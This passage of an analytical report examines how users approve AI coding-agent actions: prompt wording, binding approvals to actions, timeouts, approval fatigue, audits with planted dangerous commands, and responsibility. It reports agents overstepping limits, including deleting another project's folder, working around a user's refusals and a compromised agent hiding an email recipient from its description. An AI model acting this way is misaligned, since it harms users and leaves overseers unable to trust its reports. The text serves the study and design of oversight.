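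Rules about consequences are also technically hard to apply, because software has to recognise which tools have which consequences. Yan built a model-based classifier for this and checked it against the labels of three human annotators. Under a "never" rule, it failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools the rule should have covered and wrongly stopped 4 per cent of the others. Sending doubtful cases to the user reduced the misses to 11 per cent but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7 per cent.

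Yan suggests that, before people choose "ask", they see examples of the actions that will trigger a prompt. The software could also build narrower rules from their answers. For example, after a user has approved several messages to the same colleague, it could offer to allow future messages to that colleague and keep asking about messages to everyone else.

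## Wording the request and handling silence

When an agent asks a user to approve an action, how well the user can judge it depends on what the prompt shows. Coding agents mostly show the command they are about to run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a prompt from Codex after a user asked it to replace one word in one file. The prompt contained a script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, made the replacement and then searched for both words. The user had to work through the script to learn that it would change one word in a file just outside the project folder.

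Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. They count the user's review of actions as a cause in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent run everything without confirmation prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. A few reports belong to both groups.

We can't tell from these figures how often uninformative prompts lead to damage. Only 158 of the reports describe confirmed harm, while 49 describe a demonstrated attack and 83 a flaw with no demonstrated effect. People also choose which failures to publish. Better wording would not have directly helped the 80 users who saw no prompt, although Zhong and colleagues argue that long runs of unreadable prompts drive people to switch prompts off.

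Short commands can be as hard to judge as long ones. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. So a confirmation prompt has to describe the command's effect as well as the command itself.

### A poor prompt and a better one

A coding agent could easily produce this prompt for the remote branches:

> Run this command?
>
> `git push origin --delete $(cat /tmp/stale.txt)`
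>
> Yes / Yes, and don't ask again for git push / No

The branch names are in a file that the prompt doesn't display. The user also has to know that "origin" is the shared server and that this form of "push" deletes things there. The middle option would allow every later push, including one that overwrites a colleague's work.

A better prompt would look like this:

> Delete 12 branches from the shared server?
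>
> Nine are already merged into the main branch, so deleting them loses no code. The other three contain work that is not in the main branch: payments-retry (Dana), new-search (Dana) and old-login (Tom).
>
> A backup on this computer can restore all 12.
>
> Delete the nine merged branches / Delete all 12 / Keep all 12 / Show the full list and the command
>
> Your answer covers only these branches as they are now. If you don't answer, they stay on the server.

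Now the user knows what will happen, whose work is at risk and how to get it back. The partial option lets the user delete nine branches without risking the other three, which a yes-or-no question would not allow. The request includes Dana's and Tom's names because the user may need to ask them before answering.

However, this prompt takes longer to read. It makes sense for a deletion on a shared server, but a user who got a prompt this long for every file edit would soon stop reading them.

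### Tying the approval to the action

If the agent is wrong about the nine branches, or planted text has misled it, a clear and confident prompt makes the mistake more convincing. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue in *Approve What, Exactly?* that an approval protects the user only if it covers exactly the action that runs and a compromised agent can't produce it.

They borrow the second condition from European payment rules. When a customer confirms a remote payment, the confirmation code has to be linked to the amount and the payee, and the code stops working if either changes. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway, separate from the agent, that does the same for tool calls:

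1. The gateway converts the proposed call into a fixed description of the tool, its arguments and the context.
2. It builds the approval card from that description. Any explanation from the agent appears in a box marked as untrusted.
3. It computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the description does, and the user's phone signs it.
4. It runs only the stored description, once, and only before the approval expires.

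In one example from Kodathala and colleagues, a user asks a compromised agent to email a report to their boss. The agent adds a hidden copy to another address and omits it from an otherwise accurate description of the email. The researchers asked 15 language models to approve or refuse the request. All 15 approved when they saw the agent's description, and all 15 refused when they saw the gateway's card, which listed both recipients.

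With the gateway's card, the models caught 98 per cent of all the attacks in this test, up from 30 per cent. They also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a placeholder left in the test material. The results support changing who writes the card, but no people took part, so the test didn't measure how often a busy user would notice the extra recipient. Signing on a separate phone gave no measurable improvement over a trusted confirmation on the same computer.

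Many products lack this link between the approval and the action. Of the eight agent runtimes where Kodathala and colleagues could check it, four allowed the action to be changed after the user approved it.

The description should include each branch's name and latest commit. If Dana adds work to payments-retry while the user is deciding, the description no longer matches and the deletion should fail. Git already supports this kind of conditional deletion. The gateway could list the names and commits from the command itself, but "already merged" is the agent's finding, so it belongs in the untrusted box unless the harness runs that check too.

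### How far one yes reaches

An approval can cover one action, every similar action in a session, or every similar action until someone removes the permission. Users often choose the scope with the same click that approves the action. The Codex prompt for replacing a word included an option not to ask again about that kind of edit. In Claude Code, a prompt for a shell command can offer "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves the command and sends later ones to the automatic reviewer.

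Claude Code better separates the decision to allow an action from the decision to apply that answer in future. According to Anthropic, when an agent in auto mode first tries to read a file outside its working folders, the user can say yes or no, and can apply either answer to just that read or to future ones as well.

Standing permissions are risky because they usually cover a whole tool, while the danger depends on how the agent uses it. Someone who permanently allows file searches so that the agent can find a price list has also allowed it to search their home folder. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a system that offers narrower choices, such as allowing searches only within the sales folder. ConLeash compares each later call with what the user has approved, looking at where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what the call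 does with it. If the call goes beyond what was approved, ConLeash asks the user again.

In a test of ConLeash, 16 people each did three tasks with it and three with ordinary prompts. Participants chose a standing permission in 46.3 per cent of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3 per cent with ordinary prompts. Because of those permissions, 41.9 per cent of tool calls ran without a new prompt. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference.

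The study's 16 participants, recruited through departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn, are too few to show how users in general would behave. The study also didn't measure whether people understood the option they chose. Before the test, only three of the 16 said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. Some may have picked the narrow permissions for the same reason. Still, a narrow permission exposes less than a broad one, even when someone grants it carelessly.

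Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers, in which they had labelled 291 tool calls as going beyond what the user had approved. A permanent permission for the whole tool would have let all of them through. Claude Code's auto mode stopped six, and ConLeash flagged 278. In one session, an agent deleted a folder belonging to a different project, and auto mode approved this as an ordinary local file operation. The comparison favours ConLeash because the labels follow its own definition of a boundary, and many of the 291 calls may have been harmless.

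ConLeash can't put a time limit on a permission, so a user can't tell it to "allow this for today". This matters because "always allow" clicks keep widening an agent's permissions and nothing systematically narrows them, as Wang and colleagues observe of the 21 production systems they surveyed. OpenClaw avoids part of this problem by ending an approval when the run that requested it closes. Permission to delete the branches could reasonably last only for the clean-up, since a user who approves deletions today probably isn't thinking about next month's.

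### When nobody answers

The better prompt above ends with what will happen if the user doesn't reply. Products differ in how they handle silence, and a single product may handle it differently for permission prompts than for clarifying questions.

In an interactive session, Claude Code waits indefinitely for approval, which protects the branches but can leave the agent idle all night. In an unattended run, usually started by a script, it denies any call that needs approval unless the developer has arranged another way to approve it, such as an allow rule. "Don't ask" mode never waits for input, so it also denies clarifying questions, and the agent then has to choose an interpretation or finish without that part of the task.

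Treating silence as a denial is usually cautious, but not when the agent is asking to be more careful. In Cursor, a coding agent built into an editor, a request to switch modes expires after 15 seconds. In *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user describes explicitly asking for a plan, turning to another task, and returning to find that the agent had treated plan mode as rejected. This removed a safeguard the user had requested. Cursor's staff confirmed that the software reports a rejection if the request expires while the user is in another window.

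Some products go ahead if the user hasn't responded after a delay. Google's coding agent Jules presents a plan before it writes any code, and if the user navigates away, a timer eventually approves the plan, according to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*. Since January 2026, a second agent has critiqued plans that need no human approval, which presumably include those approved by the timer. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports that this agent reduced task failures by 9.5 per cent. Jules works on a copy of the repository in a virtual machine, so a bad plan is more likely to waste time than to destroy anything. Using the same timer would be reckless for a plan that included deleting branches from the server.

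Claude Code briefly gave users 60 seconds to answer a clarifying question before it picked an answer itself and carried on. In timonweb's *make claude code wait for your answer again*, one user objects that choosing lunch can take longer than that. By early July 2026, Anthropic had made waiting the default again, and users who want a timer can set it to 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes.

Thariq, the Anthropic developer who maintains the question tool, explained on Hacker News that questions had been unexpectedly blocking long jobs. He apologised, and said that the timer should have been optional and listed in the release notes. He added that he had not really meant the tool to be "a safety gate", but that some users had come to treat it as one. To a user, "Should I include the remote branches?" looks like a request for permission, whichever tool the agent uses to ask it. If the timer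 runs out and the agent takes that as a yes, only a permission prompt or a reviewer can still stop the deletion.

Codex questions can also carry a timer. Mercer (2026) explains in *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* that the software running the agent may settle a question when time runs out, and that at the end of July users were still asking OpenAI for a setting to turn this off. Mercer argues that silence should never count as consent to grant a permission or take a destructive step.

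Cursor's software used to tell its agent that the user had skipped questions when the user had not. *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay* (Baillie, 2026) describes eight sets of questions that Baillie left unanswered. Each time, after between 18 minutes and more than three hours, the agent received a message that the user had skipped the questions and that it should continue. This happened once while Baillie was typing an answer. Cursor's staff traced the fault to dropped idle connections, and since version 3.10 the agent keeps waiting for an answer.

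An agent that receives "skipped" can reasonably infer that the user saw the question and didn't mind, whereas "no reply" should make it more careful. OpenClaw handles this better by returning a failed result when a question times out, so the agent can carry on without mistaking silence for an answer.

Agents can also work on something else while they wait for an answer. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a feature that lets Codex ask a question without halting its turn. With such a feature, the branch agent could tidy the local branches before the user replies. This fits the model of shared attention, under which an agent should continue work that doesn't depend on the answer.

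If the user doesn't reply, it is reasonable for the agent to choose an answer after a delay, provided the user can easily reverse the choice later. Otherwise, the agent should leave the action undone, as long as waiting doesn't make anything worse.

### A migration that stops halfway

Suppose an agent is converting an online shop's customer addresses to a new format. It puts up a maintenance page, which stops customers from ordering. It then has to copy the addresses into the new format, delete the old ones, start the new version of the shop and take the page down. Partway through the copying, it finds 340 addresses with country codes it can't interpret and asks whether to drop them or mark the country as unknown. The user is on a flight and will answer in three hours. The shop normally takes in $100 a minute.

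Waiting loses $18,000 in orders. The other ways of handling silence also work out differently here than they do for the branches:

| If nobody answers, the agent | Twelve remote branches | Half-finished migration |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | The branches stay on the server | The shop stays closed for three hours |
| Treats silence as a no | The branches stay, and the agent reports that it left them | The shop stays closed unless the agent can go back to the old format |
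| Ends the run | The branches stay, and the user has to restart the task | The shop stays closed, and no agent is running to reopen it |
| Proceeds after a delay | Colleagues may lose work | The shop reopens, possibly with 340 wrong addresses |
| Continues other work | The agent tidies the local branches | The agent copies the remaining addresses, but the shop stays closed |

Proceeding is the worst choice for the branches, but it may be the best for the shop if the agent keeps the original codes. The agent could save them in a separate table, mark the 340 country entries as unknown and reopen the shop, and the user could correct the entries after landing. Dropping the addresses would reopen the shop just as quickly but could lose those customers' details.

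The agent could have avoided most of this by asking earlier. A search for unfamiliar country codes changes nothing, so it could have found the 340 addresses before putting up the maintenance page. The same question and the same three-hour wait would then have cost the shop no orders:

| When the agent asks | Orders lost during the wait | What the user can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Before the maintenance page goes up | None | Drop the addresses, mark them unknown, correct them or postpone the migration |
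| During the copying | $18,000 | The same, though every further minute of thought costs $100 |
| After deleting the old addresses | $18,000 | Only what is possible without the original codes, unless someone restores a backup |

A workable rule is that before an agent asks, it should leave things in a state that can safely last until the slowest likely reply. It should look for problems first and ask its questions before any step that interrupts a service or can't be undone. If a question comes up later, it should finish or reverse the current step, whichever is safe and within what the user has approved, and then ask. If it can do neither, it should immediately tell whoever can respond what is getting worse and what it will do if nobody replies. The user should have agreed to that fallback beforehand.

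The harness may also block an attempt to reverse a step. Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocks production migrations by default, but it judges each action separately, so it could conceivably approve the maintenance page and then stop the migration. In an unattended run, the harness could then deny the command that reopens the shop because nobody is there to approve it. A user who approves a migration should also approve the commands that undo its steps, and the developer of an unattended run should allow those commands before it starts.

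Zhong and colleagues build this kind of safe state into a filesystem, YoloFS, for files on the user's own computer. The agent can run commands without asking about each one, but YoloFS keeps every change in a separate staging area. After each command it takes a snapshot and shows the agent what changed, so the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot if something went wrong. At the end the user reviews the combined changes, and only the user can decide whether to apply them to the real files. YoloFS still asks before the agent reads sensitive files, because reading a password can't be undone.

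Agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes seemed to the agent to fit its goal, but they stayed in the staging area, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99 per cent of the time with or without YoloFS, but needed the user less often with it.

With YoloFS, the user judges what a command actually did, so the agent doesn't need to predict its effects in the prompt. But YoloFS can't hold back changes on other machines. The command to delete the remote branches would take effect on the server at once, so the agent would still have to ask before running it.

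## Checking whether an approval is a real decision

If an agent asks before deleting branches from a shared server, the user will very probably say yes. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. In an earlier article, it reported 93 per cent.

If nearly all requests are harmless, a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that most users aren't reading the prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a model to classify about a million tool calls that customers' software had made through the company's public interface, and only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which isn't subject to boredom, approved 713 of the 720 requests (99 per cent) in the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, a higher rate than that of Claude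 Code's users.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer approves 990, and someone who clicks yes without looking approves all 1,000. Their approval rates differ by only one percentage point, and a few mistaken refusals of harmless requests would hide even that difference.

To tell whether people approve requests carefully or out of habit, we need to know how they answer requests they should refuse. Real ones are rare, and nobody records the ones that people approve without noticing the problem. Researchers can instead show people a fake dangerous request, record the answer, and make sure that nothing dangerous runs.

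### Anthropic's planted-command test

Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the prompt's text had changed.

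The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how often they disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught very little that the reviewer missed. If they had checked, with the same level of attention, everything it let through, they would have stopped 6 of the remaining 116 commands.

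Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. If the testers who clicked fastest also reached the most prompts, some of the drop would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

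Anthropic ran this study itself and published it to justify making automatic review the default. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands or report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, so we can't tell how well they distinguished the two. The testers worked in a borrowed environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they probably read less carefully than a developer who could lose a customer database to one command. But people who know they are being evaluated might also be more careful than usual. The test is good evidence that people can approve an obviously dangerous command, but the 13.6 per cent is a poor estimate of how often a particular developer would catch one.

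The reviewer's 89 per cent may also overstate how well it performs. An earlier version missed 17 per cent of real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. When Anthropic reported that result, it acknowledged that automatic review is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions is weaker evidence than the tester study. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious at level 7 or above on a scale from 0 to 10, where level 7 is the level for deleting rows from a production database.

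The comparison is observational, since users chose their own modes. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode than in manual mode, auto mode's percentage falls even if auto mode is no safer.

### Requests that people refuse more often

Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of single permission requests. So largely the same people, using the same product, do disagree with the agent when it asks about a plan rather than a single permission.

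Part of the difference is probably that someone who rejects a plan is often asking for a better one, and a plan contains many things to disagree with. Plans also give people more to judge. In the production systems that Wang and colleagues surveyed, the most informative displays were plans and previews of file changes, while most prompts about a single command showed one raw line. A user who can't read a delete command can still see "remove stale branches" in a plan and object that the team uses some of those branches.

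Even so, someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later call, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out.

People can also refuse single actions when they understand what is at stake. In Yan's study, where participants who saw every action blocked about 60 per cent of the unrequested ones, their answers depended on the action:

| Action the user had not requested | Approved by participants who saw every action |
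|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 12 of 34 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 11 of 34 |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 |

Nearly everyone accepted the phone call, which is free and might help, but few wanted strangers to know they were away from home. People clicking yes out of habit would not have produced these differences.

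We can't conclude that these participants were four times as careful as Anthropic's testers. They saw only 18 items, written as plain descriptions instead of commands. They might have wanted to refuse more than a third of the actions, so they had a reason to keep looking. A tester who has seen 50 harmless commands has little reason to expect the next one to be different. Anthropic's testers also faced a clearly dangerous command, while several of Yan's unrequested actions were things a reasonable person might want.

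Browser makers dealt with the same problem long before coding agents existed. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt used Firefox and Chrome data to observe more than 25 million real warnings. People clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fake websites, and about a quarter of Chrome's. Most of these warnings therefore stopped people, although many security experts had thought that people ignored warnings.

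Browsers show a security certificate warning when they can't verify who runs a site. People continued past a third of these warnings in Firefox but 70.2 per cent in Chrome. The browsers had different users and differed in other ways, so this wasn't a controlled test of warning design, but Akhawe and Felt took the gap as evidence that the way people experience a warning can greatly affect their response. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of coding agents, draws on this research and notes that people pay less attention to repeated warnings and that displaying a request doesn't ensure people understand it.

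People usually browse the web without seeing a warning, but permission prompts are a normal part of using a coding agent. People therefore see far more of these prompts than browser warnings, and have even less reason to treat each one as a warning.

### How practitioners explain their decisions

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them, and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). Many look only at part of a request, such as the file name or the command.

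Most respondents said their attention depends on the request. About three quarters check more carefully when the agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6 per cent do so when a request is unexpected. Nearly all are more willing to grant read-only access, and more than 80 per cent are more willing when the agent works in an isolated environment or when the limits of its access are clear. However, 61.7 per cent would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1 per cent would never give it full administrative control of the computer.

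On this account, a single approval takes little thought because the practitioner has already sorted requests into kinds. This is a sensible use of limited attention. It works if the request is what it looks like, but the practitioner would treat a harmless-looking command as harmless even if it ran a destructive script.

A third of the participants also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" once the requests became familiar. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster. Another interviewee had three hours to deliver some work, so he had the agent generate it, tested that it ran and shipped it without reading anything.

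These accounts are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's test. If three quarters of practitioners really check deletions and privilege changes more carefully, they should catch more than one clearly dangerous command in seven. Perhaps practitioners working on their own projects are more careful than hired testers. People also tend to overestimate how carefully they read. In addition, Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts and online communities, which may have attracted people with strong views about permissions. Self-reports can show when people believe they slow down, but they can't replace measuring what people catch.

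Participants' sense of control isn't a reliable guide either. In Yan's study, people reported feeling highly in control under all three permission designs, including the one where they let through the most unrequested actions.

Salerno and colleagues warn developers not to treat repeated approval as a preference. If a user has approved 20 deletions, software that learns from past answers might start approving the next ones automatically. But the user may have been tired or rushing and approved them out of habit, without considering each one, and the software would then treat that habit as standing permission.

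For an approval to be a real decision, saying no must also make a difference. One interviewee refused several requests while debugging with Codex. The agent then stopped asking and carried on by another route, and he couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limits he thought he had set. Users often want the agent to find another route, but "don't delete these branches with this command" and "don't delete these branches" are different refusals, and most prompts offer a single button for both. Salerno and colleagues recommend giving users a way to rule out an entire approach.

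### Leaving the prompts behind

Many users deal with repeated prompts by turning them off. As of June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. By its count, 5 per cent allow any shell command, and another 43 per cent have rules for running languages such as Python, which permit essentially the same things. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also found that 62 per cent had used the mode that bypasses permissions or had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

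OpenAI's staff do much the same. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority let Codex run every command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. One configuration file permanently allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with its restrictions switched off.

These choices make the approval rate harder to interpret. Someone who has allowed all Python commands no longer sees prompts for them, so the 97 per cent rate doesn't include those commands. The remaining prompts come disproportionately from users who kept them on and from commands that no rule covers. The approval rate could therefore stay the same, or even fall, while users review less of what their agents do.

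Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, from about 5 per cent of turns for those with around ten sessions to about 9 per cent for more experienced users.

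Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anything safer. Anthropic sells agents and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the data are at least consistent with it.

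They are also consistent with less supervision. People who reach 750 sessions differ from those who try the product ten times, and some of the rise in automatic approval may just be users changing a default they disliked from the start. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* observes that even experienced users intervene in fewer than 10 per cent of turns. When people do interrupt, the most common reasons are that Claude needs missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent) and that it is slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). Few interruptions seem meant to stop something dangerous.

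Some actions also finish before a user watching the agent can stop them. A user can stop an agent that is rewriting a program badly and restore the old version, but a command that deletes branches from a server finishes in about a second. *From Delegation to Action Approval* notes that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces, so reviewing the finished code may not help either.

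Claude also stops on its own to ask for something, and on the most complex tasks it asks for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The third column below is this text's addition:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | What the user has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | A preference |
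| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Information about what happened |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The intended meaning |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | A login or permission to use something |
| To get approval or confirmation | 11% | Usually a yes or no |

Only about one stop in nine asked for a simple approval. Users can't answer most of the others without thinking, though someone in a hurry can always pick the first approach the agent listed. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, so these figures don't measure how useful its questions are.

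### What an inattentive approver is worth

The earlier formula for asking, $g\,E[U^+] - b\,E[U^-] - c$, gives the value of inattentive approval. As before, $g$ and $b$ are the shares of good and bad actions that the user approves, and $c$ is the utility lost to each prompt.

Take 1,000 proposed actions. Suppose 990 are harmless and worth 1 each, while the other 10 would each cost 100. A prompt costs 0.02 in time and attention, so asking about everything costs 20. These pay-offs are invented. If the user approves every harmless action, the total is

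$$990 - 1000b - 20$$

| Who decides | Requests approved | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and everything runs | – | −10 |
| A perfect approver | 99.00% | 970 |
| An approver who misses 86.4% of dangers | 99.86% | 106 |
| An approver who misses 95% of dangers | 99.95% | 20 |

Anthropic's testers missed the planted command 86.4 per cent of the time, and about 95 per cent of the time after 50 prompts. The approval rates of the perfect approver and the inattentive ones differ by less than one percentage point, but the perfect approver catches many times more harmful commands.

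Even the approver who misses 95 per cent of dangerous actions does slightly better than having no approver, because each caught action saves 100. Asking stops being better than acting when the approver misses 98 per cent, or when dangerous actions are rare enough. With one dangerous action in 1,000 instead of ten, running everything is worth 899, while asking someone who misses 86.4 per cent is worth about 893. With ten dangerous actions that each lose 1,000, the same approver's total would be −7,670, and the user would do better to stop using the agent than to rely on these prompts.

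An automatic reviewer that missed 11 per cent of dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless ones would be worth about 876, before subtracting the cost of running it. The two rates come from different tests by Anthropic, so the comparison is rough. It also treats all dangers as equally serious. If the ones the reviewer misses are the worst, its advantage could disappear.

Asking less often could help mainly by preserving attention. Suppose a sandbox safely handled 900 of the harmless actions, leaving 100 prompts, and the user then caught 60 per cent of the dangers, about the same share as the people who approved every action in Yan's study. The total would rise from 106 to 588. Only 18 of the 482 gained would come from showing fewer prompts, and the rest would come from catching more dangers. Nobody has shown that cutting prompts would improve attention this much, so the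 effect is worth measuring.

### Auditing approvals

An organisation that relies on human approval should check that its approval process stops the actions it is meant to stop. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if people in banks and similar firms approve an agent's actions as a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the firm's policy states. It calls for evidence such as how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, whether they can see its consequences, and how they respond to harmless test proposals that contain a serious error.

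A practical audit could go as follows:

1. Tell users that some prompts will be tests, without saying when, and explain each test after they answer it.
2. Write dangerous requests that fit the user's real work, and give each one a harmless twin that looks similar.
3. Have the harness intercept every test so that nothing runs, whatever the user answers, and keep the exchange out of the agent's conversation.
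4. Place the tests at random points, both early and late in sessions.
5. Record the time spent on each prompt, and the rates of rejection and editing for each type of request.
6. Repeat the audit after changing the prompts, the rules or the people who review.

A test that plants dangerous requests also needs harmless twins, because a user who refuses everything would catch every planted danger. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) uses such pairs to test automated approvers of shell commands. Each dangerous task has a twin with the same request and command, but in the twin the command runs a harmless tool. Approvers that judged only the text blocked both alike. CAPER, which runs the command and then judges its observed effects, blocked only 1.0 per cent of the harmless twins.

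People would have the same difficulty as the automated approvers if the prompt showed them only the command, so a poor prompt may be the reason a test fails. In the remote-branch example, both prompts could ask to delete 12 branches, but in the dangerous version three of them contain work that exists nowhere else. If the user can learn this only by searching the repository, the audit should count a wrong approval against the prompt as well as the user.

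The pairs provide estimates of $b$ and $g$. A team that refuses 40 of 100 planted dangers and 35 of the 100 twins is hardly telling them apart, and with the invented pay-offs above its approvals are worth about 24. If it refused only two of the twins, its catch rate would be the same, but its approvals would be worth about 350.

Time per prompt is hard to interpret on its own. A two-second approval of a familiar test command can be sensible, and a ten-minute one may mean that the user was away from the screen. Comparing types of request is more useful. If people spend no more time on a deletion from a shared server than on a routine file edit, they probably aren't adjusting their attention to the risk. Approvals given faster than anyone could read the prompt are a stronger sign of trouble.

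Rejection rates should also be calculated separately for plans, file edits, network access, deletions and messages. A single average can hide that users reject some plans but approve every deletion. A low rate in one category isn't necessarily a problem, but it shows where to plant tests.

To measure change over a session, the audit should test the same people early on some days and late on others. This avoids the weakness in Anthropic's figures, where the early and late results came from different testers. Changes over weeks matter too. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review code written by AI agents and found that approval rates rose over time, by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of GitHub Copilot's work and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of Devin's. Its analysis of the effort reviewers put into comments suggests that habituation explains the rise better than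 a simple growth in justified trust. However, 35 per cent of the reviewers whose approval rate moved by at least five points became stricter.

An audit needs a fair number of tests. If one developer catches three of 20 planted dangers, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 38 per cent, which is far too wide to judge an individual. If a team of 50 takes two tests each and catches 14 of 100, the range narrows to roughly 8 to 22 per cent. Pooling the results also makes the audit less like a trap for individual employees. Planting many more tests would give better estimates but could make people unusually alert, so the audit would no longer measure their ordinary attention.

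The developer should use the results to decide how to handle each type of request. If users miss most planted deletions, the developer can show the consequences more clearly, block deletions with a deny rule, or send them to an automatic reviewer first. If users catch most dangers early in a session but few later, shorter sessions or fewer prompts may help. For code review, *Habituation at the Gate* recommends rotating reviewers, inspecting long runs of consecutive approvals a second time, and showing reviewers how their approval rate has changed alongside the defects that later appeared. Similarly, when one user has approved 50 deletions in a row, a team could have a second person check a sample of them.

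## Who is responsible for an approved action

Suppose the user lets the agent delete the twelve remote branches, one of which, payments-retry, held the only copy of three weeks of Dana's work. The user seems responsible for clicking yes, but the agent also chose the branches, its developer designed the prompt, and the company let one employee delete a colleague's work.

An approval can give the agent authority to act, make the user deserve blame if the action goes wrong, and affect who is legally required to honour a transaction or pay for a loss. It often has some of these effects without the others. Someone who gives an agent a bank card may owe money for a purchase without having done anything wrong, and someone who approves a deletion without looking has been careless even if a backup prevents any harm.

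Users can also pass on only the authority they have. In March 2026, according to the US law firm FBT Gibbons, a federal court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, which makes an AI shopping agent. The court found that the agent may have violated federal hacking law even though its users had expressly authorised it to act, because their permission did not override Amazon's ban. The injunction is not a final judgment, but the reasoning resembles the objection Dana would make, that the user had no right to give away her work.

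### Knowledge and control

Aristotle excused people for what they did under force or through ignorance. Most philosophers still think someone is to blame for a result only if they had enough control over their actions and knew, or should have known, what they were doing.

Suppose a user approves their fortieth opaque command of the day, which deletes whatever branches a hidden file lists. The user was free to click "No", but had less control over how carefully they were reading by then. People can't sustain their attention at will, and Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands the more prompts they had seen.

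The user didn't know that Dana's work was on the list, but they could see that the command would delete something and that they hadn't read the list. On this view, their ignorance is a weak excuse, because they could have checked by opening one file and instead risked someone else's work.

But the user would have to do the same for every prompt. At two minutes each, forty prompts a day would take 80 minutes, nearly all of it spent on harmless commands. It seems unfair to blame people for falling short of a standard that hardly anyone could meet while using the product as intended.

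Philosophers often trace blame in cases like this back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but chose to drink before driving. The user could have taken a break after the twentieth prompt, or written a rule against deleting remote branches. But tracing also leads to whoever decided that an ordinary working day should include forty prompts.

### How prompts shift blame onto the user

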